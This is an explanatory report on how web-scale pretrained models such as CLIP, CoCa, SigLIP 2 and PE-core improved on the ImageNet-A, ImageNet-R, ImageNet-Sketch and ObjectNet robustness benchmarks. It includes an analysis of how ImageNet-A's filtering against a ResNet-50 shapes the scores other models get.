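# How far web-scale pretraining has closed the gap on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet and ImageNet-Sketch

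## The four test sets and the models tested on them

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet are four sets of labelled pictures from 2019 and 2020 that researchers use to test image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. The pictures differ by design from the ordinary web photographs used to train classifiers at the time. ImageNet-A contains photographs that a standard classifier had already got wrong, ImageNet-R includes paintings and toys, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, and ObjectNet shows household objects at odd angles. Classifiers that did well on ordinary photographs got most of these pictures wrong. Models trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images have since passed 90% accuracy on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R. Researchers still dispute how much of that rise comes from better recognition and how much from training data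 that already contained similar pictures.

### ImageNet and top-1 accuracy

ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch take their names from ImageNet, a database of photographs arranged by the nouns of WordNet, a dictionary database of English. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. Researchers often call this collection ImageNet-21K, and usually use "ImageNet" to mean the much smaller part used in a yearly competition. Since 2012 that part has had 1,000 classes, with 1,281,167 training images, 50,000 validation images (50 for each class) and 100,000 test images whose labels the organisers hold back.

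ImageNet's organisers searched for each class's names on several image search engines, in English and other languages, and paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to confirm that each picture showed the object. When the organisers checked 1,500 test images by hand, they found five labelling errors. Two features of the collection matter for the rest of this report. First, *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) points out that the instructions to annotators read "photos only, no painting, no drawings", so a model trained only on ImageNet sees few drawings or toys. Second, many of the classes are very similar, and 120 of the 1,000 are breeds of dog.

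Each image has one label. A classifier scores every class, and its top-1 accuracy is the share of images whose labelled class scores highest. ImageNet validation accuracy is top-1 accuracy on the 50,000 validation photographs.

### Where the test images came from

ImageNet-Sketch is the oldest of the four test sets. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019) built it for *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* to test a training method meant to stop a network from relying on patches of texture and colour, which give little help in recognising sketches. They searched Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each of the 1,000 class names, restricted the search to black and white, collected 100 results per class and deleted the wrong ones by hand. Where fewer than 50 good sketches remained, they filled the class up with flipped and rotated copies. The paper gives the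 total as 50,000 images, but the copy available through TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, has 50,889. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012, labelled 12% of the sketches correctly.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues released ImageNet-A two months later in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded photographs from iNaturalist (a site where people post and identify wildlife), Flickr and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and kept only those that a standard classifier got wrong. The set has 7,500 images in 200 of ImageNet's classes. They chose classes for which mistakes would be serious, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle, rather than minor, such as mixing up Norwich and Norfolk terriers. They left out rare animals, products whose look had changed since 2012, such as the iPod, and classes that often appear in the same picture, such as "sink"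 and "medicine cabinet". Graduate students memorised the class list and picked the final images by hand. The team estimates that people label about 90% of them correctly.

People post photographs they like on the web, and these show objects from the usual side in the usual place. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) argued in *ObjectNet* that classifiers benefit from these habits. They paid workers to photograph objects in their own homes. Instructions on the workers' phones specified the room, the object's rotation and the viewpoint. The researchers chose all three at random, so a chair may lie on its back in a bathroom. They kept 50,000 of 95,824 photographs, in 313 classes of household object. Of those classes, 113 also exist in ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in them. Seven human annotators scored around 95%.

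The ObjectNet licence forbids training models on the images. Each image has a red border one pixel wide, which testers remove before use. The border lets anyone search the web for ObjectNet images and check whether a training set contains them. In 2019, Barbu and colleagues were already worried about test images leaking into training data.

The youngest set, ImageNet-R (the R stands for renditions), comes from the 2020 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues and contains 30,000 images in 200 classes. The team searched mainly on Flickr for class names paired with words like "cartoon", "origami", "tattoo" and "toy". Mechanical Turk workers removed pictures that did not show the object, and graduate students checked the rest. The 200 classes differ from ImageNet-A's because the choice depended partly on which objects people like to depict. Strawberry renditions, for example, were easier to find than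 radiator renditions. ImageNet-R also includes line drawings from ImageNet-Sketch, without the mirrored duplicates, so the two sets share some pictures and are not fully independent tests.

All four sets are out-of-distribution with respect to ImageNet, meaning that their images are of a kind its training data lacks. They may not be out-of-distribution for a model trained on other data. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem From High Train-Test Similarity?* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2023) notes that nothing guarantees it for a collection of 400 million web images. The paper that introduced ImageNet-R raised the same problem about a model trained on Instagram pictures, which did far better on the set than the other models. It noted that Instagram is full of artistic renditions and that, without the training images, there was no way to tell whether ImageNet-R was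 a shift for that model at all.

### Matched class subsets and the gap

Accuracy on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-A is not directly comparable to ordinary ImageNet validation accuracy, because the tests differ in their classes as well as their images. ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A each use 200 classes instead of 1,000, so a classifier has fewer wrong answers to choose from. Those classes are also easier to tell apart, since the makers deliberately removed look-alikes. A fair comparison uses a matched class subset, which consists of the ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same 200 classes. The model chooses only among those 200, and its other 800 scores are ignored. The gap is the accuracy on this subset minus the accuracy on the shifted set, in percentage points.

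Hendrycks and colleagues did this for ImageNet-R and called the matched set ImageNet-200. Their results, turned here from error rates into accuracies, include these four:

| Model | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet-R | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.1% | 36.1% | 56.0 |
| ResNet-50, pretrained on ImageNet-21K | 93.0% | 37.2% | 55.8 |
| ResNet-152 | 93.2% | 41.3% | 51.9 |
| ResNet-50, adversarial training | 74.9% | 31.4% | 43.5 |

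A ResNet-50 reaches only about 76% on all 1,000 classes, so comparing its 36.1% on ImageNet-R with that figure gives a gap of about 40 points, which is 16 points too small. The last row shows why a gap should be reported with both accuracies. Adversarial training, in which the model is trained on images with tiny, deliberately harmful changes to their pixels, gives the smallest gap of the four, but it does so by making the model much worse on ordinary photographs. It also makes the model worse on renditions.

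Standard classifiers score 90% or more on ordinary pictures of ImageNet-A's 200 classes, but Hendrycks and colleagues measured about 2% on ImageNet-A itself for DenseNet-121, which was not used to choose the images. ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so it needs no subset.

ObjectNet has 313 classes, but an ImageNet classifier has no output for 200 of them. Barbu and colleagues therefore compared models on the 113 shared classes and found drops of 40 to 45 points for six networks published between 2012 and 2018. The shared classes are slightly harder than the average ImageNet class, so limiting the ImageNet baseline to them lowers it only a little. The class names also don't match exactly. Where one ObjectNet class covers several ImageNet classes, testers have to pool the model's scores for them, and the choice of names alone can change a model's result by a couple of points.

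### Four families of model

The baseline in most of this work is a ResNet trained on ImageNet alone. ResNets are convolutional networks, which pass small learned filters over the image in layer after layer. The number in the name is the number of layers. A ResNet-50 has 25.5 million adjustable weights, and a ResNet-152 has about 60 million.

A second family consists of large networks trained on labelled web images. In recent years these have mostly been vision transformers, which cut a picture into square patches and let every patch exchange information with every other. In a name like ViT-L/14, the L stands for "large" and the 14 is the width of a patch in pixels. The labels on web images are easy to collect but noisy. Hendrycks and colleagues tested a convolutional relative of the ResNet that was trained to predict the hashtags on about a billion Instagram pictures before it was trained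 on ImageNet. Google pretrained several of its models on JFT-300M, a private collection of some 300 million labelled images. Outsiders cannot inspect it, so it is hard to say which images those models had been trained on.

Contrastive image-text models do without a list of labels. The best known is CLIP, from OpenAI, which Radford and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained on 400 million pictures with the text that accompanied them on the web. CLIP has two networks, one for images and one for text. Each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow, and the similarity of an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their arrows. In training, CLIP receives 32,768 image-text pairs at a time. If s(i, j) is the similarity of image i and text j, the loss for image i is

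−log [ exp(s(i, i)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(s(i, j)/τ) ]

where the sum runs over all the texts in the batch and τ, the temperature, is a small number that the model also learns. The loss falls as the image moves closer to its own text than to the other 32,767. A mirror-image term does the same for each text. OpenAI did not publish its training pictures, so much of the later research uses OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation that can train on LAION-400M, a public collection of image-text pairs.

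Self-supervised image models learn from pictures without labels or captions. SimCLRv2 and BYOL, which Radford and colleagues included in their comparisons, learn to give similar embeddings to two altered versions of the same photograph, such as two different crops. Such a model can group similar pictures but doesn't link them to class names, so it needs a further step before it can be tested on ImageNet classes.

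### Zero-shot classification, linear probes and fine-tuning

A contrastive image-text model can classify without that further step. Suppose a test has three classes, lighthouse, castle and goldfish, and the picture is a cartoon of a lighthouse. The tester writes a short text for each class, such as "A photo of a lighthouse.", and the text network turns the three texts into embeddings. The image network does the same for the cartoon. Say the similarities come out at 0.27 for lighthouse, 0.25 for castle and 0.18 for goldfish. The predicted class is simply the one with the highest similarity, or, in the notation of Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Finetune Like You Pretrain*,

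ŷ = arg maxₖ cos( f(x), g(T[cₖ]) )

where f is the image network, g the text network, and T[cₖ] the sentence made from the name of class k. To get probabilities, one divides the similarities by τ, which CLIP's training does not let fall below 0.01, and applies the softmax, the same exponential formula as in the loss. With τ at 0.01 the three numbers become 88%, 12% and about 0.01%. A difference of 0.02 in similarity has turned into a fairly confident answer.

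This is zero-shot classification. Radford and colleagues use the term when a model has not trained on the test set, but the objects need not be new to the model, and CLIP's training data surely included many captioned images of lighthouses. Accuracy also depends on the wording of the text. A bare class name can be ambiguous (ImageNet has both the bird and the machine called "crane"), and using the template "A photo of a …" instead raised CLIP's ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 points. Averaging the embeddings of 80 such templates added another 3.5 points.

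A linear probe uses the same image network but not the text network. The tester freezes the image network, runs the labelled ImageNet training photographs through it, and fits a linear classifier, in effect one list of weights per class, to the resulting embeddings. The zero-shot method also ends in a linear classifier, but the text network supplies its weights. On ImageNet, zero-shot CLIP did about as well as a probe trained on 16 labelled photographs of each class. A probe can be fitted to any model with an image network, so it is the natural test for the self-supervised family.

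Fine-tuning updates the weights of the whole network by training on ImageNet. It usually gives the highest ImageNet accuracy, and developers of large models trained on labelled web images have commonly released them only after fine-tuning. Radford and colleagues preferred probes for their comparisons, partly because fine-tuning can hide weaknesses in what a model learned during pretraining.

The choice of classifier can move accuracy on the four sets in the opposite direction from accuracy on ImageNet. When Radford and colleagues replaced CLIP's zero-shot classifier with a probe fitted on ImageNet, accuracy rose by 9.2 points on ImageNet but fell by 1.9 points on ImageNet-A, 2.8 on ImageNet-Sketch, 3.8 on ObjectNet and 4.7 on ImageNet-R. The image network was the same in both cases, so the losses come entirely from the new last layer. Radford and colleagues could not say whether the effect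 was peculiar to CLIP, or whether fine-tuning the whole network would do the same.

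## How filtering against one model makes ImageNet-A hard

Unlike the other three sets, ImageNet-A contains only pictures that a ResNet-50 misclassified. A low score can therefore reflect how hard the pictures are, the choice of ResNet-50 as the filter, or both.

### The filtering procedure

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded far more pictures than they would keep, because few get through the filter. For dragonflies alone they collected 81,413 pictures from iNaturalist. They took the labels from the people who had posted the pictures. If they had started from the original ImageNet test set, some classes would have had no pictures left after the first round.

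Two ResNet-50s served as the filter, both trained on ImageNet. One then received further training on the 200 classes of ImageNet-A. For the other, the team simply ignored the scores of the remaining 800 classes. Each network classified ten crops of every picture (the four corners and the centre, each also in mirror image). A picture stayed in only if

- neither network labelled any of the ten crops correctly, and
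- neither network gave the correct class a confidence above 15%.

Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, write the confidence condition as

max over θ of p_θ(y | x) < 0.15

where x is the picture, y is its true class and θ runs over the filter networks. This condition removes near misses. Without it, the set could include a picture to which a network gave 40% for dragonfly and 45% for mantis, and a slightly different network might well get that picture right.

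The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly pictures and left 8,925. Some mistakes were very common among the remaining pictures of all classes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, so the team kept at most 15 pictures of each mistake. That cut the dragonfly pictures to 1,452. Graduate students then chose 80 by hand, looking for clear pictures that showed only one of the classes. With more time, they could have chosen hundreds more.

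Checking by hand matters more here than in an ordinary test set, because the filter raises the share of wrong labels. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 downloaded pictures are mislabelled, and the network errs on 10% of the other 9,900. The filter keeps 990 correctly labelled pictures and nearly all of the mislabelled ones, so the share of wrong labels rises from 1% to about 9%. The students caught most of these but not all. For *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021), volunteers went through the finished set and discarded 127 of the 7,500 pictures. Some contained objects from several classes, others were unrecognisable even to someone who knew the label, and one labelled "cucumber" showed an eyeshade.

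### Transfer to other networks, and attempts at a remedy

Hendrycks and colleagues then tested networks that had played no part in the filtering. DenseNet-121 scored 2.2%, VGG-16 scored 2.6% and the old AlexNet 1.8%. They also trained a new ResNet-50 from scratch, and it scored 2.2%. This new network became the baseline for a series of attempted remedies:

| Change | ImageNet-A accuracy |
|---|---|
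| None (ResNet-50) | 2.2% |
| *Different training images, same network* | |
| Adversarial training | 1.7% |
| Training photographs repainted with textures from artworks | 2.3% |
| AugMix (blends several altered copies of a picture) | 3.8% |
| Cutout (blanks out a random region) | 4.4% |
| Mixup (blends two pictures and their labels) | 6.6% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one picture onto another) | 7.3% |
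| *More data, same network* | |
| Pretraining on Places365, a set of labelled scenes | 1.6% |
| Pretraining on ImageNet-21K | 11.4% |
| *Different network* | |
| ResNet-152 | 6.1% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d), which splits its filters into groups | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-50, which works at several scales within a layer | 14.6% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-small, a vision transformer | 19.1% |
| DeiT-base, a larger one | 28.2% |

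Adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-A. Jia and colleagues found the same with CLIP in 2026, when adversarially fine-tuned versions scored 34.2%, below ordinary CLIP. The other ways of altering the training images added at most about five points, while pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which has about ten times as many pictures as ImageNet-1K, added nine. A ResNet-50 fine-tuned on 80% of ImageNet-A still scored below 2% on the rest. If the filter had left a simple regularity in the pictures, the model would probably have learned it.

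Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that better architectures were the most promising route. DeiT's lead is hard to interpret from their table alone, because its developers trained it with Mixup and other heavy augmentation, and Mixup alone had raised a ResNet-50 by four points. *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) compares both kinds of network under the same training recipe. A small transformer with about 10 million weights still beat a ResNet-18 with about 12 million by a large margin on ImageNet-A. DeiT-small also beat the ResNet-101, which has about 45 million weights, by 3.4 points.

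### The selection effect

Another reason to be careful with the table is that all the tests of augmentation and extra data used a ResNet-50, the same design as the filter.

Suppose researchers collect 10,000 photographs and a filter model F labels 90% of them correctly. They keep the 1,000 that F got wrong, and F now scores 0%. It would score 0% however easy the collection was. If F had labelled 99% of the photographs correctly, the researchers would have kept 100 of them, and F would score 0% on those. Now take three other models that also label 90% of the original collection correctly, so that each makes 1,000 errors of its own:

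| Model | Errors on all 10,000 | Errors on the 1,000 that F missed | Accuracy on the filtered set |
|---|---|---|---|
| F, the filter | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0% |
| A, almost the same errors as F | 1,000 | 980 | 2% |
| B, partly the same errors | 1,000 | 600 | 40% |
| C, errors unrelated to F's | 1,000 | 100 | 90% |

On the full collection the four models are equally good. On the filtered set their scores run from 0% to 90%, and the only thing that separates them is how far their errors overlap with F's. If E_F and E_G are the sets of photographs that F and another model G get wrong, then

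accuracy of G on the filtered set = 1 − |E_F ∩ E_G| / |E_F|.

Filtering also magnifies small improvements. Suppose a fifth model, D, correctly classifies 100 photographs that F gets wrong and otherwise matches F. Its accuracy is 91% on the full collection, one point above F's, and 10% on the filtered set, where F scores zero. The gain is ten times larger on the filtered set because that set is a tenth the size of the collection and contains every photograph on which D improved. For the dragonflies, where 8,925 of 81,413 pictures passed the filter, the gain would be about nine times larger.

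Taori, Dave and colleagues found a similar pattern when they compared 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They plotted each model's accuracy on ImageNet-A against its accuracy on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes. The plot bends sharply at the accuracy of a ResNet-50. Less accurate models score close to the 0.5% that guessing would give. Among more accurate models, each extra point of ordinary accuracy goes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. ObjectNet and other unfiltered sets show no such bend. The first models lost less accuracy on them, and later models have recovered it more slowly. The match between eight and nine is only rough support for the example, since Taori and colleagues measured ordinary accuracy on ImageNet photographs and not on the downloaded pictures. The position of the bend is better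 evidence, because nothing about the photographs themselves explains why it should fall exactly at the filter model.

*Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* makes a similar comparison with ImageNetV2, a second test set built by imitating how ImageNet's validation images were chosen. The 2019 paper reports that ImageNet-trained models lose 11 to 14 points on ImageNetV2. A network from the same family scored 10.2% on ImageNet-A.

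Taori and colleagues point to a similar case in language research. SWAG is a test of commonsense reasoning whose makers also filtered the questions with models. When it came out, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later BERT, a new language model from Google, scored 86%.

The clearest experiment that varies only the filter also comes from language. In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four sets of questions separately with each of 18 language models. Their method trains many simple classifiers on a model's embeddings and drops the questions that most of them answer correctly. Stronger filters made the questions harder for nearly every model. On one set, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering, and none scored above 45% after filtering with the strongest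 model. But filtering hurt models from the filter's own family most. Every model except the weakest, which were already near the bottom, dropped several places in the ranking when tested on questions it had filtered itself. The order of the other models also changed with the filter. Human annotators had agreed least on the questions that survived, so wrong or doubtful labels had a larger effect on the scores.

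If the same is true of images, ImageNet-A's early scores overstated how hard its photographs are, especially for ResNets. Some of the later rise would then come from models making different mistakes from the 2015 ResNet-50 used as the filter. The comparison of remedies may also have favoured new architectures over new data, since changing the architecture makes a model differ more from the filter than adding data does.

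### Weaknesses the networks share

Selection alone cannot explain the low scores, however. If DenseNet-121's errors had been unrelated to the filter's, it would have scored close to 90% on ImageNet-A, like model C in the example. It scored 2.2%, like model A. Hendrycks and colleagues take this as evidence that the networks of the time shared weaknesses. They note that models do not always share errors in this way. In one language test, GPT-1 did not reliably fail on questions that BERT got wrong, although it is the weaker model. The ResNet-50 that they trained from scratch also supports their view. It has the filter's design but none of its weights, and it still failed on 98% of the pictures, so the errors are not specific to one training run.

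This account only partly explains the transformers' results. DeiT-base misclassified 72% of ImageNet-A, far more than the roughly 10% expected if its errors were unrelated to the filter model's, but it correctly classified the other 28%, all of which the filter model got wrong.

The networks may all have the same difficulty with objects in complicated scenes. Or their shared weakness may come from ImageNet, since they all learned from the same 1.28 million photographs, in which the object is usually large and close to the centre. Researchers have tried to settle this by changing the pictures and testing the networks again.

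### Backgrounds, object size and resolution

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate pictures and noticed that networks often rely on what surrounds an object. For example, networks associate wood with nails, snow with shovels, and feeders with hummingbirds. Other mistakes involved the object itself. Networks labeled thin lines spreading from a point as "harvestman", a long-legged relative of spiders, and labeled pictures of a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel, depending on the frame.

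Li and colleagues studied how much the background contributes to errors on ImageNet-A. They first compared pictures of the same class in ImageNet and ImageNet-A. ImageNet's stingrays are nearly all in water, while some of those in ImageNet-A lie on a shore. The red foxes in ImageNet-A take up much less of the frame than those in ImageNet. The researchers then ran a ResNeXt-50 on 100 random ImageNet-A pictures and drew heat maps of the regions that contributed most to each answer. The network got six right. It labelled one stingray a volcano with 88% confidence. For about 70% of its errors, the highlighted region did not overlap with the object at all.

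Next, ten volunteers drew a box around the object in every picture. The researchers cut out the boxes, enlarged them to the usual input size, and ran the same networks again without any further training:

| Network | Whole picture | Object only, enlarged |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 25.2% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 4.8% | 29.4% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 5.9% | 34.8% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.1% | 49.3% |
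| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.7% | 59.6% |

EfficientNet-B7 is a large convolutional network that takes bigger images, and AdvProp adds adversarial images to its training. The first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because the filter makes ResNet-50 start from zero, so changing the pictures cannot lower its score. The other networks' scores could have fallen, but they rose by between 11 and 29 points.

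Cropping removes the background and makes the object larger. To separate these effects, Li and colleagues fed the ResNet-50 the cropped objects at the size they had in the original input. It scored 16.9%, so removing the background accounts for about two thirds of the gain and enlargement for the rest. Enlargement matters most for small objects, which are common in ImageNet-A. In 3,020 of the 7,373 cropped pictures (41%), the object's longer side is at most a quarter of the side of the picture. Doubling the size of the crops raised accuracy from 7.6% to 27.5% on objects between a sixteenth and an eighth of the picture, but only from 11.9% to 13.8% on objects that fill more than half the picture.

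Small objects are hard to recognize because networks usually receive a photograph that has been shrunk until its shorter side is 256 pixels, then cropped to the central 224-pixel square. The students who checked ImageNet-A judged by eye whether each photograph was clear, but an object an eighth of the picture wide is only about 28 pixels wide when it reaches the network. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) compares several modified ResNets with DeiT on ImageNet-A. The ResNets trail DeiT at 224 pixels, but the gap narrows considerably at 320 pixels. The paper suggests this is because ImageNet-A's objects tend to be smaller than ImageNet's.

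Li and colleagues gained only one to four points by retraining several classifiers at a higher resolution, 800 by 600 pixels. They gained more by training an object detector, which finds and labels each object separately, using only ImageNet photographs that already had bounding boxes. With a ResNeXt-101 inside it, the detector scored 22.3%, against 7.4% for the same network as a plain classifier at the same resolution.

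In *ImageNet-Hard*, Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested zooming by resizing each picture to 36 scales, taking nine crops at each, and counting a picture as solved if a network classified any of the 324 versions correctly. ResNet-50 solved 66.7% of ImageNet-A this way, but that figure means little on its own, because 324 random guesses among 200 classes would include the right one about 80% of the time. A more informative result is that ResNet-50 solved 55.7% with a smaller set of 36 crops, against 18% for guessing, although the researchers had used the correct answers to pick the best crops.

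They also tried methods that don't use the correct label. Enlarging each picture and cropping the centre raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.6%, and the centre was by far the most useful place to crop in both ImageNet-A and ObjectNet. They warn that a network could therefore improve on these sets just by learning to zoom in on the middle. Taking the most confident answer over many zoomed-in crops raised ViT-B/32, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet, from 9.6% to 24.7% on ImageNet-A, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. The gain therefore reflects something particular about ImageNet-A's photographs rather than a general benefit of taking more crops.

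Much of the difficulty remains after cropping. The ResNet-50 still got three quarters of the hand-cropped objects wrong, and the best network in the table got 40% wrong. To compare networks with people, Li and colleagues built a smaller set, ImageNet-A-Plus. They dropped pictures with very small objects, trimmed the backgrounds to about the proportion usual in ImageNet, and filtered again with a ResNet-50. Two trained volunteers scored 79.5% and 76.7% on 600 of these pictures, while EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp scored 49.6% on the full set of 3,286. The sample of people is tiny, and two others had failed the qualifying test. The second round of filtering also lowers the scores of networks that resemble a ResNet-50. Even so, a gap of nearly 30 points is hard to attribute to backgrounds, since the researchers had removed most of them.

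Larger training sets seem to weaken the dependence on size and position. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) tested networks on cut-out objects pasted onto unrelated backgrounds, varying each object's position, size and rotation. The networks became less sensitive to all three as the amount of pretraining data grew. Taesiri and colleagues saw a related difference in CLIP, which scored 71.3% on ImageNet-A with the standard single crop. Zooming in on the centre helped every ImageNet-trained network they tested but lowered CLIP's accuracy.

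## How accuracy rose from ResNets to web-scale models

Most of the rise in accuracy on the four test sets came in one step, when OpenAI released CLIP in early 2021. Later models have added smaller gains. The table below gives the scores as percentages. The ResNet-101 in the first row is an ordinary classifier trained on ImageNet alone. The other rows are zero-shot results, meaning nobody fitted a final classifier to ImageNet's labels. Most of the figures come from a comparison in *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The CLIP row comes from *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), which has no ImageNet-Sketch results.

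| Model | Date | Weights in image network | Input width (pixels) | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 2015 | 0.045 billion | 224 | about 76 | 4.5 | 39.8 | 27.6 | 36.6 |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | early 2021 | 0.3 billion | 336 | 76.2 | 77.2 | 88.9 | – | 72.3 |
| BASIC | Nov 2021 | 2.4 billion | 224 | 85.7 | 85.6 | 95.7 | 76.1 | 82.3 |
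| CoCa | May 2022 | 1.0 billion | 576 | 86.3 | 90.2 | 96.5 | 77.6 | 82.7 |
| LiT-22B | Feb 2023 | 21.7 billion | 288 | 85.9 | 90.1 | 96.0 | – | 87.6 |
| EVA-CLIP-18B | 2024 | 17.5 billion | 336 | 83.9 | 88.9 | 95.6 | 74.3 | 83.6 |
| SigLIP 2 (g) | Feb 2025 | 1.1 billion | 384 | 85.0 | 90.5 | 96.6 | 77.4 | 88.0 |
| PE-core G | Apr 2025 | 1.9 billion | 448 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 88.2 |

Small differences between rows mean little, because the figures come from different teams with different test code. For example, Bolya and colleagues report BASIC's ObjectNet score as 82.3%, while Djolonga and colleagues report 78.9%.

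### From ResNet-101 to CLIP

Radford and colleagues compared CLIP with a ResNet-101 because the two are equally accurate on ImageNet's validation photographs. CLIP scored 73 points higher on ImageNet-A, 49 higher on ImageNet-R and 36 higher on ObjectNet. The ImageNet-A figure somewhat exaggerates the difference, since that set consists of pictures a ResNet-50 misclassified, and a ResNet-101 makes many of the same mistakes.

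*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* also covers seven shifted test sets, including these four. In it, Radford and colleagues report that a ResNet-101 makes about five times as many mistakes on the seven sets as on ImageNet's validation photographs. CLIP models closed up to 75% of this accuracy gap.

ALIGN, a contrastive image-text model that Google published the same year as CLIP, achieved similar results. It scored 76.4% on ImageNet, 75.8% on ImageNet-A, 92.2% on ImageNet-R and 72.2% on ObjectNet.

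### From CLIP to Perception Encoder

Google's BASIC (combined scaling of batch, data and model size) had an image network about eight times the size of CLIP's. *Combined Scaling for Zero-shot Transfer Learning* (2021) reports 85.7% accuracy for BASIC on ImageNet, more than nine points above CLIP.

*CoCa* (2022) introduced a Google model trained both to write captions for images and to match images with captions. It was the first model in the table to pass 90% on ImageNet-A, and its scores on ImageNet validation and ImageNet-Sketch are still the highest there.

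LiT-22B was trained differently. Djolonga and colleagues first trained a vision transformer with 22 billion weights on an extended version of JFT, with about 4 billion images and 30,000 possible labels. They then froze it and trained only a text network to place each caption near the frozen network's embedding of its image, a method called locked-image tuning (LiT). They did the same with two smaller image networks. ObjectNet accuracy rose from 82.5% with about 1 billion weights to 84.9% with 4 billion and 87.6% with 22 billion, while ImageNet accuracy rose by only 0.7 points.

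Size alone does not determine the ranking. EVA-CLIP-18B, an openly available model trained on about 2 billion image-text pairs, has an image network with more than 17 times as many weights as CoCa's, but beats CoCa only on ObjectNet. Google's SigLIP 2 scores higher than EVA-CLIP-18B on all five tests with about a sixteenth as many weights. SigLIP models use a different loss from CLIP's. They learn to predict whether a given image and text belong together, instead of picking the right text out of a whole batch.

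PE-core G is the largest contrastive model in Meta's Perception Encoder family. Bolya and colleagues trained it on 5.4 billion public image-text pairs, using each pair about 16 times on average. They then trained it briefly on 22 million videos, using eight frames from each and captions written by other models. The video stage raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 91.2% to 92.6% and on ObjectNet from 87.1% to 88.2%, but on ImageNet validation by only 0.2 points. PE-core G still misclassifies about 555 of ImageNet-A's 7,500 photographs. Its scores on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch are close to those of CoCa, a 2022 model, but it is more than five points ahead on ObjectNet.

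### Comparison with ordinary ImageNet accuracy

PE-core G's zero-shot accuracy is 85.4% on the ImageNet validation set. It is 11.1 points higher on ImageNet-R, 7.2 points higher on ImageNet-A and 2.8 points higher on ObjectNet, but 8.9 points lower on ImageNet-Sketch.

In 2021, zero-shot CLIP already scored higher on ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A than on ImageNet, though only by about one point on ImageNet-A. LiT-22B was the first to do so on ObjectNet, in 2023. No model in the table scores as high on ImageNet-Sketch as on ImageNet. The smallest gap is 7.6 points, for SigLIP 2, compared with nearly 50 for the ResNet-101.

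ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R each use only 200 fairly distinct classes, so a score above 85.4% doesn't by itself show that a gap has closed. The matched subsets described earlier are a better comparison. A ResNet-152 labels 93.2% of ordinary photographs correctly when choosing among ImageNet-R's 200 classes, and PE-core G recognises paintings, toys and tattoos of these objects more reliably than that. PE-core G's 92.6% on ImageNet-A is about what standard ImageNet classifiers score on ordinary pictures of the same classes. But PE-core G would very probably score well above 85.4% on ordinary pictures of either set of classes, so some gap may remain on both datasets.

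ImageNet-Sketch covers all 1,000 classes, so the 8.9 points are a real difference between sketches and photographs for this model.

### Model size and input resolution

Bolya and colleagues released PE-core in three sizes. They trained the two smaller models partly by distillation, in which each learned to reproduce the image-text similarities computed by the largest model.

| Model | Weights in image network | Input width (pixels) | ImageNet validation | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch | ObjectNet |
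|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PE-core B | 0.09 billion | 224 | 78.4 | 62.4 | 88.7 | 66.1 | 71.9 |
| PE-core L | 0.32 billion | 336 | 83.5 | 89.0 | 95.2 | 73.4 | 84.7 |
| PE-core G | 1.88 billion | 448 | 85.4 | 92.6 | 96.5 | 76.5 | 88.2 |

Accuracy on ImageNet-A depends on these choices far more than accuracy on the other test sets does. Going from B to L adds 26.6 points on ImageNet-A, against 5.1 on ImageNet validation. Similarly, SigLIP 2 rises 29 points on ImageNet-A, from 55.0% for the B model at 224 pixels to 84.3% for the L model at 384 pixels, while its ImageNet validation accuracy rises by about five. Web-scale pretraining has not closed the gap on ImageNet-A for small models, since PE-core B still scores 16 points lower there than on ordinary photographs.

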